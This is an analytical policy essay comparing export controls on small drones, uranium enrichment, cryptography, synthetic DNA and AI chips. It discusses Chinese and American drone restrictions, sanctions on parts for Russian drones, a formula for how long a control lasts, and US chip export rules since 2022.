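Aviation authorities have tried to control how people fly drones rather than who can buy them. The United States has required owners to register drones over 250 grams since December 2015, apart from several months in 2017 when a court exempted hobbyists. Registration helps the police only if they recover the drone. In December 2018, reported drone sightings disrupted about 1,000 flights at London's Gatwick airport, and the police never charged anyone.

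A drone with remote identification broadcasts an identifying number, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the authorities can match the number to a name, as with a car's number plate. The EU has required remote identification on most new drones since January 2024, and American regulators began to enforce their version that March. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the local police forces it interviewed knew little about the system or how to use it.

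No-fly software, or geofencing, stops a drone from taking off near places such as airports. DJI introduced it in 2013, and in 2017 it extended the forbidden zones to much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was using its products. No American law required these restrictions. In January 2025, a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of service. A few days later, DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss, saying that the decision should rest with the operator.

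It's hard to say how much these rules have achieved. The Federal Aviation Administration still receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but some are mistaken, and nobody knows how many there would be without the rules. The rules probably prevent a good deal of careless flying, since most owners don't want to lose a drone or pay a fine. The rules do much less to stop people who use drones to smuggle drugs into prison yards.

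### Chinese export licences

China announced its first broad restrictions on exports of drones and related equipment on 31 July 2023. The equipment included some engines, lasers, communication equipment and anti-drone systems, according to Reuters' *China curbs exports of drone-related equipment amid U.S. tech tension* (2023). For complete drones, Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 539/2023* (2023) describes a control that would last at most two years from 1 September. According to TurDef, a defence news site, it covered drones that could fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes, weighed more than 7 kilograms at take-off or 4 kilograms empty, and had certain other features, such as a powerful radio. DJI's Mavic, which both armies in Ukraine used heavily for reconnaissance, weighs about 900 grams, below both weight limits.

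A year later China replaced the temporary control with a rule based on how the drones would be used. Fortune (2024) reports that exporters could no longer sell any civilian drone for military purposes, even a model that needed no licence. China also added infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors to its control list. Caixin Global (2024) reported that DJI could benefit, because it no longer needed permission to export some consumer models. The new rule restrained sellers only if they knew what the customer intended, and they could deny knowing.

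China's latest restrictions took effect on 18 November 2026. Exporters now need licences for certain drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and electric motors, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). BlackSeaNews' *Китай обмежив експорт компонентів для дронів, зокрема реактивних двигунів, автопілотів та радіомодулів* also lists jet engines and autopilots. Russia uses some of the engines in long-range attack drones built to an Iranian design. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China but said the controls still left out some critical parts. Exporters can still sell the controlled parts with permission, as Vivdych notes in *Licensed, not banned* (2026). It is too early to tell what effect the controls will have, which depends on how many licences China refuses.

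### American restrictions on foreign drones

The United States has restricted drone imports because officials worry that Chinese drones could send data to China or stop working in a crisis, and because they want an American industry to replace Chinese suppliers. The restrictions are not meant to reduce the total number of drones.

Controls on small drones began with government purchases. Since 2022 the Pentagon has listed DJI among companies that it says support the Chinese military, and the listing stops the department from buying DJI's products. DJI sued, and in August 2026 an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case. *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026) quotes the judges as finding "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the Pentagon's conclusions.

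The wider restriction came in December 2025 from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. A drone needs a radio, and nearly every radio device needs FCC approval before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List of equipment it is barred from approving. According to Autonomy Global, the components include motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers. The FCC said models it had already approved could stay on sale and owners could keep flying their drones.

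The commission soon narrowed the ban by exempting drones that the Pentagon had cleared and, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, drones made in the United States with at least 65 per cent American parts by cost. It later exempted toys, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). In July 2026 the commission extended exemptions for some drones and components from countries other than China until January 2028.

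That month the FCC also proposed to end sales of models it had already approved. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) reports that one proposal covers existing products from nine companies, including the agricultural drone maker XAG. The other covers foreign drones with any "military-grade" feature. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, lists laser ranging, thermal cameras, spraying equipment, docking stations, the ability to fly in swarms, and a weight of 55 pounds or more. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, objects that search-and-rescue teams and firefighters rely on thermal cameras. The commission is trying to separate military from civilian drones by their parts, but both kinds have mostly the same parts.

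The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* describes the rules for approved equipment as still pending on 27 October 2026, and Timm still described the feature rules as proposals on 1 December. So Americans can still buy older DJI models, but the choice will shrink as those models go out of production. DJI has challenged the original ban in court.

American manufacturers that might replace DJI also depend on Chinese parts. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which bought its batteries from China. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected to wait until the following spring for new suppliers. In June 2026 China put ten more American entities on its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

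### Sanctions on parts for Russian and Iranian drones

Western sanctions have mainly targeted a larger aircraft, the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran. It has a petrol engine and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Because it can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, it comes under Category II of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Iran is not a member of the regime and sold the drone to Russia.

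The Shahed contains many Western electronics. Ukrainian intelligence took 52 components out of one and found that 40 appeared to come from 13 American companies, according to an assessment that CNN obtained in January 2023. Most of the rest came from companies in Canada, Switzerland, Japan, Taiwan and China. The companies had not necessarily sold the parts to Iran or Russia, since such chips also go into household and industrial goods and can pass through several distributors before they reach an arms factory. In FPVs, by contrast, most of the motors, batteries and radios that investigators find are Chinese.

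The United States and its allies have banned exports of these parts to Russia and blacklisted middlemen. In July 2024, for example, American officials sanctioned people and companies in mainland China and Hong Kong for buying components for Iran's drone and missile programmes. Russia responded by buying from China. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Moscow Times, China supplied nearly 90 per cent of Russia's sanctioned technology, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

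Sanctions have made Russia pay more, but they have not stopped it from producing drones. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by about 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices to other customers rose by about 9 per cent. These figures cover many goods besides drone parts, but they are good evidence that sanctions acted as a heavy tax. By Ukrainian counts, Russia launched roughly 11,000 long-range drones in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025.

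### How production grew

The figures below are rough because both governments have reasons to exaggerate their output, and officials often confuse factories' capacity with their actual production.

| | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2.2 million drones | More than 1.5 million, according to Vladimir Putin |
| 2025 | About 4 million | About 2 million FPVs planned, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
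| 2026 | 8 to 10 million | No reliable total |

РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimates Ukraine's 2026 FPV production at 8 to 9 million. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). If all 10 million were FPVs at $400 each, they would cost $4 billion a year.

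*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries under state contracts also grew, to almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. This is a rise of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline. Ukraine makes far fewer long-range drones, about 300 a day in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

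### Why concentrated supply did not prevent the spread

One company leads the market for finished small drones and one country leads the market for parts, but this concentration did not let DJI control who got its drones. DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its drones through resellers and volunteers in other countries. The company had no control over what happened to drones already in thousands of shops.

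The parts are even harder to track because they have many civilian buyers. Battery cells go into power tools and electric bicycles, and small motors go into model aircraft and robots. A Chinese official reviewing an order for motors can't easily tell where they will end up, and refusing all such orders would hurt Chinese factories far more than any army. Ordinary parts therefore spread easily. This applies less to thermal sensors and jet engines, which have fewer buyers, and China has concentrated its later controls on parts like these.

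Assembly also needs little capital. Ukrainian officials say the country had about seven drone manufacturers before the invasion and about 500 by 2025, many of which began in workshops. Refusing to sell finished drones therefore doesn't work for long. But manufacturers still need parts, so cheap assembly alone can't explain why China's position failed to hold back production.

Wartime demand made it worth paying for substitutes for Chinese parts. Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* reports that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components in 2022. *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, says that the manufacturer Vyriy got nearly 90 per cent of its components from China three years earlier and now gets 70 to 80 per cent from Ukraine. No hobby market would have paid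 for that switch. Demand for substitutes can explain why production might survive a cut-off, but it doesn't explain the early spread of drones, which happened without a cut-off. Islamic State used drones with mostly Chinese parts in Mosul, and Ukraine was still using mostly Chinese parts when it first made a million drones a year.

The simplest explanation for the early spread is that China did not try very hard to prevent it. Its companies sold to both sides, and its government chose licences over a ban. Robert Tallost of the British think tank RUSI told the Associated Press that China could direct more material to Russia while restricting supplies to the West. Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the Ukrainian drone camera company Odd Systems, said that without Chinese supplies "we are blinded". If they are right, China controls a chokepoint that it has mostly not used, and the rapid spread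 of drones does little to show that a determined supplier could not have slowed it.

### Whether China's component controls delayed production

The Associated Press spoke to a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers and found that China's controls had caused delays, raised costs and pushed buyers towards middlemen in other countries, but had not stopped the flow of parts. Skydio's battery shortage shows that a cut-off can delay even a well-funded company for months.

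Alternatives also cost more. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, said that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. With a fixed budget, a 60 per cent rise in cost would cut production by only about 37 per cent, so his larger figure implies that Western factories could not make enough parts at any price he would pay. He has an interest in keeping access to cheap Chinese parts, but Ukraine's government evidently agrees with him. CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026) reports that the government secured an exemption from EU rules to buy Chinese components, and Hood, in *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China*, treats the waiver as a sign of continuing dependence.

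However, Ukraine's drone output roughly doubled each year while the controls were in force, so they can't have restricted production severely, though they may have done so moderately. If output doubles every year, a three-month setback to the whole industry lowers production at any given date by only 16 per cent. The output totals are far too rough to show a loss of that size, and larger factories may have cut costs enough to hide a rise in the price of parts.

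Ukrainian customs data are also ambiguous. Nearly 90 per cent of imported drone parts came directly from China at the beginning of 2024, but only 28 per cent did in the first eight months of 2026. Many of the parts that now arrive from Poland and the Czech Republic were very likely made in China, so much of the change may only be that parts from the same factories take a longer and more expensive route. The controls were also not the only cause of the real shift away from Chinese parts. Ukrainian companies can redesign a domestic part in days, while a change at a foreign supplier can take months, and they feared a complete cut-off more than the licences they already faced.

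The controls probably made drones somewhat more expensive and delayed some deliveries by weeks or months. They also alerted Ukraine to the need for other suppliers before China imposed anything stricter. The parts Ukraine still can't replace are the best guide to China's remaining influence. Ukraine can assemble batteries but not make the cells, and it can design thermal cameras but not make their sensors or lenses. China has plentiful germanium, a raw material for the lenses, so its lenses are far cheaper than European ones.

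### Where drones fly

None of these policies has clearly slowed the spread of small drones. The American import ban may eventually do so among ordinary American buyers by leaving them with fewer and more expensive models, but these buyers are the least likely to misuse drones. Rules on flying have a more modest aim and have come closer to achieving it, at least in peacetime. They leave drones available and depend on most owners being willing to obey, so they work best against accidents and nuisance and are irrelevant on a battlefield.

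Remote identification may be more useful against deliberate misuse than its poor start suggests. Someone planning to attack an airport is unlikely to broadcast the drone's position, but if nearly every lawful drone does, one that sends no signal will stand out and guards can concentrate on it. This works only if police have receivers and know how to use them, and if the law lets someone at the site bring the drone down.

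## The four technologies compared

Small drones have spread the fastest of the four technologies, even though their industry is the most concentrated. Everyday encryption spread slowly for years, although a competent programmer anywhere could write it. Neither result is what one would expect from cost and concentration alone. In the table, italics mark judgements, and HHI stands for the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

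| | Uranium enrichment | Cryptography | Synthetic DNA | Small drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital needed to enter** | About $500 million in 1945; as little as $20 million by 2014 | *Almost none beyond a computer* | $10,000 to over $100,000 for a benchtop machine | $300 to $500 per FPV drone; *a workshop to assemble them* |
| **Concentration of supply** | HHI 3,176 by company, near 10,000 if supplier governments act together | *High while American companies dominated software* | HHI at least 1,835 by government, *much lower by company* | HHI at least 4,900 for finished consumer drones |
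| **Diffusion speed** | 20 countries had acquired centrifuges by 2014 | 805 foreign products by 1999; *knowledge fast, everyday use slow* | About 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA | Ukrainian makers rose from about 7 to 500 in roughly three years |
| **Distinguishability** | *Low* | *Low* | *High for an order, but falling* | *Low* |
| **Who held the lever** | Supplier governments | US government, through American companies | DNA suppliers, and governments that fund their customers | China and DJI; Western governments for some chips |
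| **What the control slowed** | *Spread* | *Use* | *Access for suspicious buyers, by an unknown amount* | *Careless flying; spread hardly at all* |
| **How long it held** | *Decades against sales of plants, years against a state building its own* | *About 15 years against willing buyers* | *In force since 2009, effect unknown* | *Weeks or months for parts* |
| **What ended or weakened it** | Simple centrifuges and better ordinary manufacturing | Online commerce, foreign rivals and open-source software, then a change of policy in 2000 | Still in force; some suppliers don't screen, and old benchtop machines have no locks | Resellers, longer trade routes and home-made parts |

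### Cost, concentration and speed

A concentrated market gives someone the means to restrict supply, but the result depends on whether they want to and whether buyers need what they sell. A small weapons programme can ignore the concentrated market for enriched fuel. Judged by concentration alone, drones should have been the easiest of the four technologies to slow, but China mostly did not use its hold on drone parts. Concentration did matter in cryptography, where a government that wanted a restriction had legal power over the companies whose products most people used.

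High capital needs helped governments control uranium enrichment only while gaseous diffusion was the method. The capital required depends on the production method, so a government that relies on this barrier has to watch for cheaper methods, including ones too inefficient for any company to use. Control was also feasible for a technology with low capital needs, since export rules restricted encryption for about fifteen years.

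Cost may still keep out small groups. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and attributes this partly to political and technical controls. A terrorist group would also need uranium, a weapon design and somewhere to work undisturbed for years, so we can't tell from the record how much cost has mattered.

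Diffusion speed is the hardest of the three to use as an explanation, because a successful control lowers it. Saying that encryption reached ordinary users late because it diffused slowly only restates the result. The explanation requires an estimate of how fast encryption would have spread without the control. The spread of knowledge is a rough guide, since governments had little success in restricting knowledge. By that measure, both centrifuges and cryptography spread quickly, although controls on products continued to have an effect for years afterwards.

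Distinguishability seems to have affected which users a control burdened. A DNA supplier can refuse one suspicious order and ship the rest, so honest customers have little reason to object. The 40-bit limit weakened encryption for banks and shoppers as well as spies, and the resulting opposition helped end it. Vaynman and Volpe developed the concept of distinguishability to explain mutual arms limits. None of these four controls is quite a mutual arms limit, but the concept also helps predict how long a government can politically sustain a one-sided control.

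### Two kinds of substitute

A substitute for the technology makes restraint easier because people can do without the technology, as a country with plenty of coal can do without nuclear reactors. But a substitute for the controlled input makes restraint harder, since it lets people get the technology despite the controls.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones, so states lost little by giving them up. Conventional forces only partly replace a nuclear deterrent. The paper argues that nuclear restraint depended more on the billions of dollars and years of work needed to build a bomb, which kept the number of possible builders small.

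Kemp's history of the centrifuge makes that last step doubtful, since most of the states that could have built a bomb after the cost fell still didn't. He suggests in an interview with MIT News that demand could be reduced further by strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons, so that a leader who seeks them is more likely to be "vilified, instead of worshipped". Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict supply or reduce demand.

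Demand and the availability of substitutes for the input fit the four cases better than any of the three headline features. The more people cared about getting around a control, the more likely it was to fail eventually. An army under attack will redesign its drones around whatever parts it can get, but most people in the 1990s would not fill in a form to get a browser with stronger encryption, and very few buyers of synthetic DNA have any reason to avoid screening.

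This explanation has two problems. Often the only sign of strong demand is the evasion itself, so the argument is circular unless there is separate evidence of demand, such as the much higher prices Russia paid for controlled goods. Demand also can't explain the early spread of small drones, which nobody was withholding at the time.

The feasibility of a slowdown depends heavily on whether the policy targets typical users, as the encryption limits largely did, or determined ones, as DNA screening does. Most DNA customers behave well, but this isn't evidence that screening can stop the rare customer who tries to evade it.

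### Money and organisation

Political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is a more formal account of why some military innovations spread faster than others. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that once states know about an innovation, its spread depends mostly on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) divides the financial part into the unit cost of the hardware and whether the technology has a commercial market. Commercial technologies usually spread faster because companies in many countries copy whatever sells. The organisational demand is high if the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task or threatens the status of its leading people.

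The aircraft carrier made heavy demands of both kinds. The British navy invented it in 1918 but was committed to battleships, and at first valued carriers mainly for planes that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. Most countries chose submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers and cost much less.

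Drones fit the theory well. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), attribute the rapid growth in drone production to commercial manufacturing, advances in autonomy and easy access to precision guidance. The Pentagon reverse-engineered their main example, the Shahed attack drone, and had a copy in service after eighteen months. Yet the United States spends less than 0.5 per cent of its defence budget on cheap precision weapons of this kind. Organisation might be the reason, though money can't be. Horowitz observed in 2018 that an air force dominated by fighter pilots had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. Small drones make organisational demands too. According to Asia Times, using first-person-view (FPV) drones effectively requires skilled operators, whom an army has to find and train.

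Enrichment fits less well. Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as expensive to adopt but requiring little organisational change from the militaries that use them, and expects more states to adopt them as the cost falls. The cost did fall, but Hymans found that weapons projects became slower and failed more often. The organisational difficulty was in running the research programme that makes the bomb, which is separate from whether generals have to change how they fight. Horowitz does allow for motives, noting that many states capable of building nuclear weapons preferred an alliance with the United States to paying for their own.

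Horowitz's theory is least useful for cryptography. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that cryptography consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose hardware and has a very wide range of legitimate uses. The theory would therefore predict rapid spread, which did happen among banks and researchers, but ordinary users waited because American companies needed licences. Both of Horowitz's factors describe the adopter, so they can't explain a delay that comes from the supplier.

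Organisational capacity is also hard to measure in advance. Horowitz applied the theory to suicide bombing, which is cheap but was never adopted by older groups such as the Provisional IRA. He used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reply that size would be a better measure. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing which groups changed their tactics can easily confirm the theory.

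### Control of the hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global economic networks tend to form around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already has. Companies build these hubs to save money, but governments with authority over the hubs can read what passes through them or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as "a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system".

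A state needs suitable laws and institutions to use its position, and Farrell and Newman's two main cases differ in whether the United States had them. Banks arrange international payments through a messaging service called SWIFT. The United States, working with its allies, could both collect SWIFT's data and have banks expelled, because it had a specialised sanctions office and had passed suitable laws after the attacks of September 2001. The European Union had no comparable regulator and could act only when its members agreed unanimously. On the internet, the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from its own companies, but it had no legal means to make them cut other countries off. Several administrations also thought open networks served American interests better.

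American controls on encryption are a close match. The government had authority over the dominant companies and already had a licensing law it could use. It also used its power over encryption sales to protect the NSA's power to read messages. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American network power is that allies will defect, because allies are the most able to build alternatives. European governments defected over the encryption limits.

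China's position in drones is as strong as any that Farrell and Newman describe, but their theory specifies only when a state can exploit a hub, not whether it will want to.

Drones are also harder to control than payment messages. SWIFT has to carry each new message and can stop at any time, whereas a motor keeps working after it is sold and can be resold in a third country. Farrell and Newman exclude markets such as oil, where there are so many suppliers that nobody controls a central point. Drone parts come mainly from one country, but thousands of resellers have much the same effect. Synthetic DNA is closer to SWIFT for now, because the supplier has to make each order and can see what the customer wants. A benchtop machine without a lock would, like a motor, keep working after the sale, and its owner could make DNA without ordering it from a supplier.

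### How a cut-off creates competitors

Buyers may already have foreign alternatives when a control begins. The control may also lead them to create new ones, which is called induced substitution.

Industries that want to export have a reason to exaggerate how available foreign alternatives are. A foreign product weakens an export control only if it is good enough, there is enough of it, and the relevant buyers will find it. Chinese quadcopters met that standard for almost everyone, but the 805 foreign encryption products met it only for buyers who searched for them.

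A common objection to using chokepoints at all is that they induce substitution. Each time one is used, the target learns what it depends on and has a reason to find a replacement. Farrell and Newman expect this and cite China, which seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. The interruption in American orders for enriched uranium in 1973 had a similar effect on America's allies.

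The objection is right that using a chokepoint pushes the target to find substitutes, but this can take a long time. Ukraine has had several years and an urgent reason to replace Chinese battery cells and still can't make its own. A government that never uses a chokepoint for fear of losing it gets no delay from it, and may lose it anyway, because a threat can be enough to make the target look for alternatives. Russia became interested in alternative payment systems after Western governments merely talked about removing it from SWIFT.

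How a technology is restricted probably matters too. A total cut-off makes it obvious that buyers need an alternative, so a control that leaves something tolerable on the market may last longer, although it denies less. The 40-bit limit left a usable product on sale, and most customers never looked for a better one. Khan's customers, similarly, spent years on bad drawings that looked like a shortcut.

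### Estimating how long a control lasts

A simple formula combines these mechanisms. Suppose that a capability requires R units of some input and that outsiders can get only B units, where B is smaller than R. Better methods divide the requirement by a factor g every year, and the outsiders' supply grows by a factor h. After t years they need R/gᵗ units and have B × hᵗ. The gap closes when these are equal:

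B × hᵗ = R/gᵗ, so (g × h)ᵗ = R/B

Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R/B) / ln(g × h)

Foreign availability raises B at the start. Induced substitution and smuggling raise h, and technical progress raises g. If g × h is 1 or less, the gap never closes.

If outsiders have a hundredth of what they need, and each year the requirement falls to a third and their supply doubles, then R/B = 100, g = 3, h = 2, and t = ln 100 / ln 6, or about 2.6 years. The shortfall drops from a factor of 100 to about 17 after one year and 2.8 after two, and disappears during the third.

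Because of the logarithm, the growth rates matter more than the size of the initial gap. Halving the outsiders' initial supply adds less than five months to the control, while stopping its growth (h = 1) extends the control to about 4.2 years. If the cut-off provokes them into tripling their supply each year instead of doubling it, the control lasts about 2.1 years, so induced substitution shortens it by roughly six months in this example. A g of 3 is at the low end of the estimates for the computing power that a given AI capability requires, which run up to 60 in *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026; not the Barnett who writes for Mechanize).

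Slow growth can make even a modest gap last a long time. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov, wrote that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while states' own abilities have grown steadily. That corresponds to a g of about 1. If a state has a tenth of the engineering capacity it needs and that capacity grows 5 per cent a year (both figures are invented), the gap takes about 47 years to close.

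The formula describes a fixed capability, but the technology keeps improving. Suppose that in the first example the newest version needs four times as many units each year, even with the best methods. The outsiders still reach the original capability after 2.6 years, but by then the newest version needs about 600 times as many units as they have. A control can therefore fail to keep a dangerous capability from outsiders even as the leaders' advantage over them grows. Which of these matters depends on whether the policy is meant to prevent a particular harm or to stay ahead of a rival.

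The estimate also assumes steady change and interchangeable units. Enrichment became cheaper in one large step when the centrifuge replaced diffusion, and nobody would have predicted that from earlier trends. Engineers with tacit knowledge are not interchangeable the way processors or kilograms of uranium are. Also, t is the time until outsiders can do something, which may be well before they do it. For everyday encryption that time was close to zero, since the input was a programmer with a computer, and the delay arose almost entirely because people didn't try.

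### Four famous cases

Four cases can't settle which feature matters most. The table has four rows of features and only four outcomes, so many explanations would fit it. The outcomes are also measured differently. Fifteen years of weak encryption is a different kind of achievement from thirty years without a sale of enrichment plants, and both durations are estimates.

These cases are well known because people fought over them. Few books would cover a control that worked quietly on a mundane technology, or one that failed at once without anyone minding, so it is unclear whether famous cases make control look harder or easier than it usually is. The cases are also not independent, because the Wassenaar Arrangement covered both encryption and drones, and officials brought habits from one technology to the next. The evidence on drones comes largely from a major war, when demand is much stronger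 than in peacetime.

Comparisons within a case are more reliable than comparisons between cases because more stays the same. Many of the same governments pursued enrichment before and after the centrifuge, with the same motive, so the change in method is a good explanation for the lost barrier. Ukraine has replaced many of its Chinese drone parts but not its thermal sensors and battery cells, even though the war and the supplier country are the same for all of them. This is good evidence that the difficulty of making a substitute matters.

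A better test would be to follow every item on an old export-control list, such as one from 1980, including the forgotten machine tools and alloys. For each item, researchers would record when a buyer outside the control regime first obtained an equivalent, and whether anyone had been trying to get one.

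## AI chips and the machines that make them

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, is the input to frontier AI that most resembles enriched uranium. It comes mainly from specialised chips. The plants that make these chips are expensive, only a few companies can equip them, and most buyers could not make their own chips for many years. But like drone motors, chips keep working after the sale, wherever they end up.

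### From the accelerator to the mine

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs very many simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training or running a model. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the leading firm's market share at about 86 per cent.

Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits of its chips with specialised design software, but the company owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits in layers on discs of silicon. Factories in Taiwan make about 92 per cent of the most advanced processors. A new factory of this kind costs around $20 billion.

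Ordinary light has too long a wavelength to draw the finest layers, so TSMC prints them with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second, and focuses it with extremely smooth mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for roughly $200 million each.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly enough to keep a fast processor from waiting. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin base with thousands of tiny connections, a step called advanced packaging. Chipmaking also relies on refined minerals such as tungsten and gallium. Gallium is a metal that goes into some chips, and China makes about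 99 per cent of the world's newly produced supply.

Akimitsu scored these markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using figures available in July 2026. Five of the seven scored above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
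| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804, by country |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

### What the scores measure

Akimitsu squares the share of every supplier that a source names. Small suppliers that a source reports only as a group count towards the total, but their shares are not squared, so each score is a minimum. The packaging score is simply TSMC's 90 per cent squared. The memory score matches shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent:

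57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

The data vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. Gallium has official production statistics, while several chip figures come from market analysts. The cloud score uses companies' revenue as a substitute for their computing capacity. The score for model use comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Chinese models received about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in the same month, which is probably not typical of overall AI use. The finding that concentration rises towards the start of the chain is fairly reliable for the physical inputs, but the low score for models is much less reliable.

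The scores also don't measure how long a buyer would need to replace a supplier. Gallium and EUV lithography have nearly the same score, but a gallium supplier should be far easier to replace. Gallium occurs in trace amounts in aluminium ore. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore processing could yield five times current production. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and companies have since announced recovery projects in at least six countries. Companies have been slow to invest because a Chinese producer could undercut them. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

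An EUV machine is much harder to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for making them.

Raising the price of a mineral would barely affect chipmakers. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), a tenfold rise in its price would raise the chip's cost by less than 1 per cent. China therefore gets leverage from gallium only by refusing to sell it.

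### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making the chips. The chip rule depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size.

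Other countries control much of the equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some less advanced equipment. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American claims of authority over goods made in other countries with American technology or tools. The December package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea.

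Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for trusted countries, and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2023 rule, but let them resume that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In September it extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension.

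The largest relaxation came in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse to let companies sell China chips like Nvidia's H200 and began to decide case by case. The H200 was two generations old by some counts but still better than anything made in China. A seller has to certify that:

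- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, or take factory capacity from chips for American customers
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships to American customers
- the buyer will check its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment

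The presumption of refusal still applied to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates.

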